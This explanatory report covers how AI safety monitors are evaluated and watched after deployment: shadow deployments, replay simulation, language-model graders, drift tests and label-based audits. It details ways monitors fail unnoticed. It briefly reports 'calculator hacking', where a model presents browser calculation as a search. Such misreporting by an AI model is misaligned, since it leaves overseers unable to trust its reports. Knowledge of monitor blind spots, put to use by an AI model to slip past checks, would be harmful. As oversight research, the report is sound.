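In a shadow deployment, a monitor runs on live traffic and the developer records its decisions without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The monitor flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% reported for its predecessor. The two figures come from quite different measurements, though Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop.

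| | Predecessor | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Increase in refusals across conversations | Share of queries flagged |
| Data | 5,000 random conversations | A month of traffic |
| Model protected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

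A conversation can contain many queries, so the same monitor would usually have a higher rate per conversation than per query. The older figure is also based on only about 19 extra refusals, so its uncertainty range is roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. The rate also depends on the rules, and Sharma and colleagues measured an FPR of about 1.74% for a system built by the same method with a different set of rules.

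Cunningham and colleagues also make a closer comparison, with their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's rate was about a third lower, though two intermediate designs had refused less than the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. This comparison is also imperfect, because the systems ran at different times and protected different models.

The results also show that a threshold set on a public dataset can produce a different refusal rate on real traffic. The researchers set thresholds for the older design and one intermediate design so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, so their refusal rates on WildChat were 1.4 and 2.6 times as high as on real traffic.

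A flag rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR,

where π is the base rate. If 1 query in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with 100% recall and an FPR of 0.04% flags 0.05% of traffic. A monitor that catches nothing and has an FPR of 0.05% flags the same share. The flag rate therefore puts a ceiling of about 0.05% on the FPR of Constitutional Classifiers++ but gives no information about its recall. Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper's figure covers all traffic and doesn't separate correct flags from mistakes.

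A flag rate of zero can mean that a monitor is missing defects. The coffee-ordering agent's quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a sample where human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. With none of the 23 caught, the rule of three implies, at 95% confidence, that the gate would catch at most about 13% of such defects.

The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ tests the system against skilled attackers but doesn't measure its recall on ordinary harmful requests.

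### Replaying old conversations

A model has no live traffic before its release, so OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe, uses conversations with an earlier model. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. A language model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers check the forecasts by running the same grader on real traffic.

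Simulation predicted the direction of changes between releases more often than "challenging prompts", prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the six changes that the prompts failed to predict involved extremism, where no model produced disallowed content on the prompts, so they couldn't show any change. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

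Nine of the 13 larger changes had already happened when the researchers made their predictions. They fixed their predictions for the other four, which involved GPT-5.4, after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, simulation was no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, but some errors were much larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

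The researchers looked for the cause of such errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. Most of the largest errors also appeared in this replay, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

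In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic, and the WildChat results identified the better of two models 64% of the time. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehavior involving tools and multi-step tasks. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so it is a poor substitute for long or tool-based conversations.

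### What carries over to testing a monitor

Deployment Simulation tests how a model behaves, whereas a monitor test measures how accurately the monitor classifies that behavior. Replay is simpler for a prompt classifier than in OpenAI's experiments, because the classifier reads only the user's message, which is already stored. For a monitor that reads replies, the new model must first write them. For an activation probe, the new model must process the stored conversation.

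A developer can use the replay to forecast the monitor's flag rate and then check the forecast after release. Replaying a deployed system's own traffic through the test software can also reveal differences between the test and the product, as it did for GPT-5.4. The estimated rate of misbehavior can be used as the base rate in the formula for precision. To measure the monitor's recall, someone must also determine which replies are harmful without relying on the monitor.

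Replay also can't show whether a user would rephrase a blocked request, because the stored conversation is fixed. Rare harms may not appear in the stored conversations at all. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### When a language model supplies the labels

Automatic graders make large tests affordable, but their errors can overwhelm a low base rate. If s is the share of harmful items that the grader recognizes and f is the share of harmless items that it wrongly labels harmful, then

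measured rate = π × s + (1 − π) × f.

With a true base rate of 0.01%, an s of 90% and an f of 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.109%, about 11 times too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the grader's error rates on items labeled by people and solving for the true rate:

π = (measured rate − f)/(s − f).

This works if the error rates are accurate. But if the developer in this example estimated f as 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible.

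The correction can also fail if the grader's accuracy depends on what it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying the same correction to both models could make the less accurate one look better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true result. A grader checked only on short English messages could cause similar errors when a monitor is tested on translated messages or long documents, so testers need to check the grader on each type of text.

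Grader errors can push measured recall in either direction. In the earlier example, the monitor caught nine of the 10 harmful requests among 100,000. A grader that recognizes all 10 but mislabels 0.1% of the harmless requests would wrongly label about 100 requests harmful. The monitor correctly left almost all of these unflagged, but they would count as misses, so its measured recall would be about 9% instead of 90%. People could correct this by checking the 110 or so requests that the grader labeled harmful.

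If a grader misses many of the same harmful replies as the monitor, the monitor's measured recall will be too high. Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful replies, so its true recall is 60%. If the grader recognizes 58 of those 60 but only 20 of the 40 that the monitor missed, measured recall is 58/78, or 74%. To detect this error, people also have to label some of the replies that both systems considered harmless, chosen partly at random, because checking only the replies that the grader labeled harmful wouldn't reveal it.

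OpenAI's researchers used the same graders before and after release, so a forecast could match the later measurement even if both were wrong. The comparison tests the simulation but not the graders, which people need to check separately.

### Uncertain labels, privacy and access

Human labels can be uncertain too. In one batch of the coffee-ordering conversations, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems. A second check designed to challenge each finding confirmed 85, rejected 22, and did neither for the other 40. A developer can report results with the disputed items counted both ways. If a monitor flags 10 of 10,000 apparently harmless requests, and reviewers agree that six are harmless but dispute the other four, its FPR is between 0.06% and 0.10%.

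Privacy rules limit which traffic a developer can study. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they removed identifying details automatically. They excluded temporary chats and business accounts, as well as conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't process. A test on the remaining conversations would include few long documents, where some monitors perform worst. Removing identifying details could also change a monitor's scores, so a developer should compare the scores before and after removal within the system that already holds the data.

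Outside testers usually can't see private traffic. They can run a publicly available monitor on WildChat, but they often can't measure the operating point of a company's own system, because they don't know its threshold or what its users send. For some misbehavior, they also lack the model's written reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and it rose much more for replies that concealed uncertainty.

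Published figures provide only some of the missing information. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that these indicators should be precision and recall, but they found that the Act specified neither the measure nor the test data. A platform using their keyword filter could therefore report an accuracy of nearly 95% without mentioning that the filter missed two-thirds of the toxic comments.

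## How can a loss of accuracy be noticed after deployment?

After deployment, a developer has every input and score but usually doesn't know which inputs are harmful. Statistical tests can detect a change in the inputs or scores, but someone has to label at least a sample of the inputs to find out whether the monitor has become less accurate.

### What unlabeled traffic can't show

The easiest number to watch is the flag rate, q = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR. Suppose the made-up monitor, with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, normally flags about 1% of requests. One week it flags 2%. Harmful requests may have risen from almost none to about 1.1% of traffic, in which case the monitor works as well as before and about half of its flags are correct. Alternatively, the FPR may have doubled, in which case fewer than 1 in 200 flags is correct. Someone who read 30 of the flagged requests would find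 about 15 harmful ones in the first case and probably none in the second.

The flag rate can also rise because the chatbot has changed. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns that a refusal can trigger a flag, so a monitor that reads replies may flag more of them after an update that makes the chatbot refuse more often.

A loss of recall is harder to see. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the made-up monitor raises 10,089 flags per million requests. If it stopped catching harm altogether, it would raise 9,999. The difference of 90 is smaller than the random variation in the count, which has a standard deviation of about 100. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) make the same point in *Regime-Conditional Verification* about the share of traffic that a classifier blocks, since missed harm never appears among the blocked items.

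Accuracy can fall even when every score stays the same. Suppose a company stops allowing its chatbot to recommend doses of medicine. Users ask the same questions and the monitor gives them the same scores, but every request for a dose that it lets through is now a mistake. No test on inputs or scores can detect this kind of concept shift. Sandoval and Topcu tested a similar change by adding a rule that a chatbot breaks by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers' detection rates were about 12 percentage points lower for violations of the new rule than for violations of the rules they were trained on.

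Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that nobody can work out a classifier's accuracy on new data without assuming something about what changed, even with perfect knowledge of the old labeled data and the new unlabeled data. The made-up monitor's flag rate of 2% illustrates this. On its balanced benchmark, 98.9% of flagged requests and 9.2% of unflagged ones were harmful.

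| What stayed the same since the benchmark | Harmful requests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and FPR (label shift) | 1.1% | 90% | 51% |
| The chance of harm in flagged and in unflagged requests (a simple covariate shift) | 11% | 18% | 99% |

Both rows match the flag rate exactly, but the monitor catches nearly all the harm in one and misses most of it in the other.

### Tests for a change in inputs or scores

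A drift test compares recent traffic with a stored reference from a time when the monitor worked well. One common test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores but only 75% of the latest 100 scores are at or below 0.1, the gap at that point is 0.20. D is the largest gap at any point. With each new input, the window of recent scores drops its oldest score and adds the new one, and the test raises an alarm if D passes a threshold.

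Short windows are poor at detecting changes that affect only a few inputs. If 5% of traffic changes, the underlying gap is at most 0.05. In one experiment in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), the threshold was 0.292 with a reference of 100 scores and 0.187 with 500. When 30% of the inputs changed, the test detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with the smaller reference and in all 10 with the larger one.

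A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up small deviations over a longer period, so it can detect weaker changes. In a simulation by Leong, it detected a change in 4% of inputs after about 930 inputs, whereas the KS test needed a change in 20% of inputs to work reliably. But when Leong tried the CUSUM test on varied harmless traffic, it raised false alarms almost every time in one run of the experiment and about 7% of the time in another. Leong has not found the reason for the difference and does not claim that the test is robust.

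Kernel tests compare embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each text. They can detect a new topic or language even if the scores stay the same. A typical test calculates

average similarity within the recent texts + average similarity within the reference texts − 2 × average similarity between the two groups,

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and falls as two embeddings get farther apart. If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0. If the similarity between the groups is only 0.4, the result is 0.4. Leong's kernel test detected all 120 of the changes it was tried on, as soon as it had a full window of 100 new inputs. A test this sensitive will also react to harmless changes, such as a new group of customers who write about a different subject.

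Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day has a 97% chance of at least one in a year, if the days are independent. Betting tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In these tests, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the scores have changed. Suppose the gambler's money grows by 20% whenever a new score is above the old median and shrinks by 20% whenever it is below. If nothing has changed, both outcomes are equally likely and the gambler can't expect to gain. If 80% of scores are now above the old median, the $1 typically grows to $100 after about 46 inputs.

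*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses Ville's inequality for monitoring. By this inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 times the starting amount therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off when nothing has changed, however long the test runs.

A betting test's limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the average score on unchanged traffic is known. Leong simulated a betting test designed to have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. With the true average as its reference, the test raised false alarms in 0% to 0.8% of streams. With an average estimated from 500 scores, it raised them in 1.0% to 4.5%. These rates are still below 5%, but each stream had only 500 inputs, and an error in the reference would matter more over a longer period. The betting test was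 also slower than the KS test with the same reference scores, taking an average of 35.7 inputs to detect a change, compared with 27.5.

### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Garg and colleagues propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence for estimating accuracy. The developer starts with labeled data on which the classifier is wrong, say, 5% of the time, and finds the confidence level that 5% of all the labeled items fall below. If 12% of new items fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 12%. In tests on image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

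The method assumes that confidence still indicates correctness in the same way after the data changes, which is risky for safety monitors. The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested gave the attacks they missed, on average, at least a 99% probability of being harmless, so this method would probably count most of those misses as correct. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes an alternative that uses disagreement between models and is meant to ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions, and its detection rates varied noticeably between runs.

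If only the base rate has changed, a developer can estimate the new one from the flag rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then suddenly flags 5% in January. Their method uses the classifier's known error rates to work backward to the true share of each class. With two classes, it is the same correction as the one for a language model grader's errors:

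π = (q − FPR)/(recall − FPR).

For the made-up monitor, a flag rate of 2% gives a new base rate of (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. The developer can then use this rate to correct the probabilities that the scores represent.

The method requires examples of every class in the training data and a classifier that does better than chance. It also assumes that harmful items look the same as before, and that harmless items do too. If the FPR has doubled instead, the formula still gives 1.1%, over 100 times the true rate of 1 in 10,000. As with a grader, a small error in the estimated FPR can also be larger than a low base rate.

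Sandoval and Topcu train probes to estimate the chance that a safety classifier's verdict is wrong. They use separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because mistakes in the first are missed harms and mistakes in the second are false alarms. The probes need labeled examples for training but none during monitoring. A CUSUM test raises an alarm if likely mistakes become more common than usual.

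Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding a category of harm that they had left out of the probes' training. They ran the test ten times for each of ten categories, and an alarm always came before the new material reached 30% of traffic. But its median share at the first alarm was 11.5%, so a new kind of harm that made up 1% of traffic could easily go unnoticed. They also acknowledge that the test can miss a loss of accuracy that doesn't change how often the probes report likely mistakes.

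### Tracking errors with some labels

With a steady supply of labels, a developer can test for lost accuracy directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, calculate an upper bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower bound on the error rate since. The system issues a warning when

lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the old error rate + tolerance.

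If the old error rate was at most 3% and the developer tolerates an increase of 2 percentage points, the warning comes when the lower bound on the new error rate passes 5%. Changes that do little damage don't trigger it. The developer can check the result after every new label and still limit the chance of ever getting a false warning to, say, 5%. The labels can arrive late or in batches.

The method does not depend on which kind of shift has occurred, but it requires independent examples and a limit on how much any single mistake can count. The labeled examples must also be representative of the traffic, so a developer can't use only decisions that users have appealed.

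The developer also has to measure the share of harmful items that the monitor misses, because when harm is rare, these misses barely affect the overall error rate.

If conditions are changing, the method tracks the average error rate since deployment, which can hide a recent problem. After 10,000 inputs with a 3% error rate and 1,000 more at 10%, the average is only 3.6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test at every step, so that old results can't hide new errors. It controls the average time between false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one. Any such method takes longer to detect small losses. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay is inversely related to the size of the increase in error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*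 (2026) aims to shorten this delay while still controlling false alarms.

Prinster and colleagues use labels to find out what kind of change has occurred. They run a main betting test on inputs and labels together and a second one on the inputs alone. If the inputs change, the system gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones, and the main test raises an alarm only if this adjustment isn't enough. If the main test raises an alarm and the input test doesn't, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed. In the medicine-dose example, this could reveal the new rule once reviewers began labeling by it.

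In experiments on three datasets, including medical spending and bicycle rentals, the main test detected concept shifts after an average of 116 to 190 labeled items. The comparable test from Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. The difference was much smaller for versions that control the average time between false alarms, which needed 102 to 156 items and 111 to 193 items, respectively. None of these experiments involved a safety monitor, and the method assumes that the reweighting is accurate.

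### How drift tests perform on safety classifiers

Leong ran a KS test on the scores of four safety classifiers: a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection. Leong tested each classifier with five such collections, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, in every combination, which made 800 runs. Each run also had a control stream of 500 harmless prompts with no change.

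The test succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%), meaning it raised an alarm after the change and none on the control stream. In the other 106 runs, it raised an alarm too early, on the control stream, or both. It never missed a change completely. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 inputs. The table averages the delay over both window sizes.

| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
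|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Prompts in Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Prompts inside long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Prompts with added suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

These results measure how well the test detects a constructed change in scores, which need not involve any loss of accuracy. The first 500 prompts were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful. A classifier that recognized every harmful prompt would score them much higher and trigger an alarm quickly, so a short delay can be a sign that the classifier is working. If a classifier gave harmful prompts the same low scores as harmless ones, it would trigger no alarm.

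The changes were also far more sudden than most real ones, and some of the collections had flaws. Leong's software cut each text off after 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only the harmless beginning of two-thirds of the long texts. Some of the paraphrases and Singlish prompts were refusals from the language model that was supposed to rewrite the originals.

False alarms could be a serious burden. They occurred in 2.0% to 9.5% of the control streams, depending on the classifier. If the same rates applied to every 500 inputs, a service with a million daily requests would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a day. To reduce them, a developer could run the test on a small sample of traffic or set the threshold for a longer period.

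Varied traffic made false alarms more common. Leong collected harmless prompts from five sources, including ordinary conversations, code and creative writing, and kept the 3,768 that DeBERTa scored as safe. With a drift threshold set on more uniform prompts, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the varied prompts lowered it to 2.6%. Leong tested this only with DeBERTa, but the result suggests that developers should set drift thresholds on their own traffic.

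### Failures that look like normal operation

Leong also tested an automatic response to alarms. For each prompt, the system produces a set of possible labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. If the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, the system can refer the prompt to a person. After an alarm, the system gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic, much as Prinster and colleagues' method does.

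This reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers without producing an error message. To calculate the weights, the system trained a simple model to distinguish old examples from new ones. The embeddings contained so many numbers that the model could separate the two groups perfectly, so no old example seemed to resemble the new traffic. Every old example got the same minimum weight, which had the same effect as no reweighting. For ShieldGemma on paraphrased prompts, the share of sets containing the correct label fell by 72.5 percentage points, and reweighting recovered only 0.5 points.

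A standard check would have missed the failure. The effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw²,

shows how many examples still contribute after reweighting, and a high value is usually a good sign. Here it was about 300 out of 300, because all the weights were equal. Reducing each embedding to 32 numbers helped on the public jailbreaks, raising the share of correct sets from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But the old examples were all harmless and the new ones were all labeled harmful, which breaks the method's assumption that only the inputs change. The exact gains may not apply elsewhere.

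A monitor can also stop working while its software keeps recording scores. Leong asked three older reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts with a limit of 16 tokens per response. Every response was empty because the models used all 16 tokens on hidden reasoning. In an earlier experiment, Leong's software had converted empty responses from such models to the highest risk score, so the models appeared to flag everything. If it had scored them as safe instead, every harmful prompt would have gotten through. With a limit of 500 tokens, at least 99 of the 100 responses from each model were valid. Developers should count empty or unreadable responses separately and treat a rise in them as a fault.

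### A working routine

There is no established standard for monitoring AI systems after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage. It lists how often to monitor and how much to rely on automation among the open questions. The routine below combines methods that compensate for some of each other's weaknesses.

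The main way to notice a loss of accuracy is a regular audit, in which people label a random sample of recent traffic whether or not a drift test has raised an alarm. Flagged items are the easiest place to start. If a monitor flags 2% of requests and 50 of 100 audited flags are correct, its false positive rate is about 1%. If only one is correct, the rate is about 2%. The audit should also include unflagged items, chosen partly by score and partly at random, although missed harm is so rare that a weekly sample may contain none. Combining several weeks of samples gives a better estimate but delays the discovery of a problem.

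The developer can also run a fixed set of labeled test items through the monitor every day. If a score changes by more than rounding error, something in the system has changed, possibly without any action by the developer. For example, OpenAI's guide shows developers how to call its moderation model as "omni-moderation-latest", a name that doesn't specify a version. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced that this model's scores had been recalibrated from its predecessor's. A customer who keeps an old threshold after such a change may get a different false positive rate.

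The fixed items should pass through the whole system, including the software that reads the score and acts on it, so they also reveal empty responses and broken rules. When the company changes its policy, reviewers should relabel the items. In the medicine dose example, the scores would stay the same, but the monitor's recall on the relabeled items would drop immediately. Fixed items can't show how the monitor handles new kinds of traffic, so the developer should add recent cases as a separate group and keep both groups out of the training data.

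Comparing the fixed items with live traffic helps to locate a problem.

| Scores on fixed items | Scores on live traffic | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed or unchanged | The model, its settings or other software changed | Undo the change, or set a new threshold and measure recall again |
| Unchanged | Changed | The traffic changed | Label a sample of recent traffic |
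| Unchanged | Unchanged | Nothing changed, or the change doesn't affect scores | Continue the regular audits and check for new rules |

Appeals and incident reports can reveal problems that the audits miss, but they are a biased sample. People appeal when a monitor blocks something harmless, and almost nobody complains that a harmful request got through. Some groups also appeal less than others. If 5% of wrongly blocked English speakers appeal but only 1% of Hindi speakers do, equal numbers of appeals mean five times as many false alarms in Hindi. Incident reports reveal missed harm, but mostly when it is serious and visible, and often long afterward. Both sources can suggest where to look, but estimating error rates still requires a random sample. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance on incident monitoring.

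The developer should decide in advance how to respond to each alarm. Leong recommends using drift alarms to decide what people should examine, not to trigger automatic action. Changing the threshold automatically could make things worse, because a rule that keeps the flag rate constant, like the one Shire and Kim tested, raises the threshold when harmful requests become more common.

Sandoval and Topcu describe a more careful procedure. After an alarm, people label new items from the current traffic. The developer uses some of them to retrain and calibrate the probes that correct the classifier's verdicts, and tests the updated probes on others. The developer deploys the update only if recall and false alarms stay within set limits of their earlier levels. If the update fails this test, the developer collects more labels, up to a fixed budget, and retrains the classifier itself only as a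 last resort.

In 100 simulated cases, this procedure restored performance within the labeling budget 79 times. With a larger budget, limited only by the available data, it succeeded 87 times. A language model supplied the labels, so success means agreement with that model, which mostly agreed with human labels.

After a successful repair, Sandoval and Topcu add the new kind of traffic to the reference for future drift tests, so that it doesn't keep triggering alarms. Leong suggests a reference that moves with the traffic when harmless requests change gradually. This also reduces unnecessary alarms, but it can hide a slow loss of accuracy, because each week's traffic looks much like the previous week's. Keeping the original reference as well lets the developer measure the total change since deployment.
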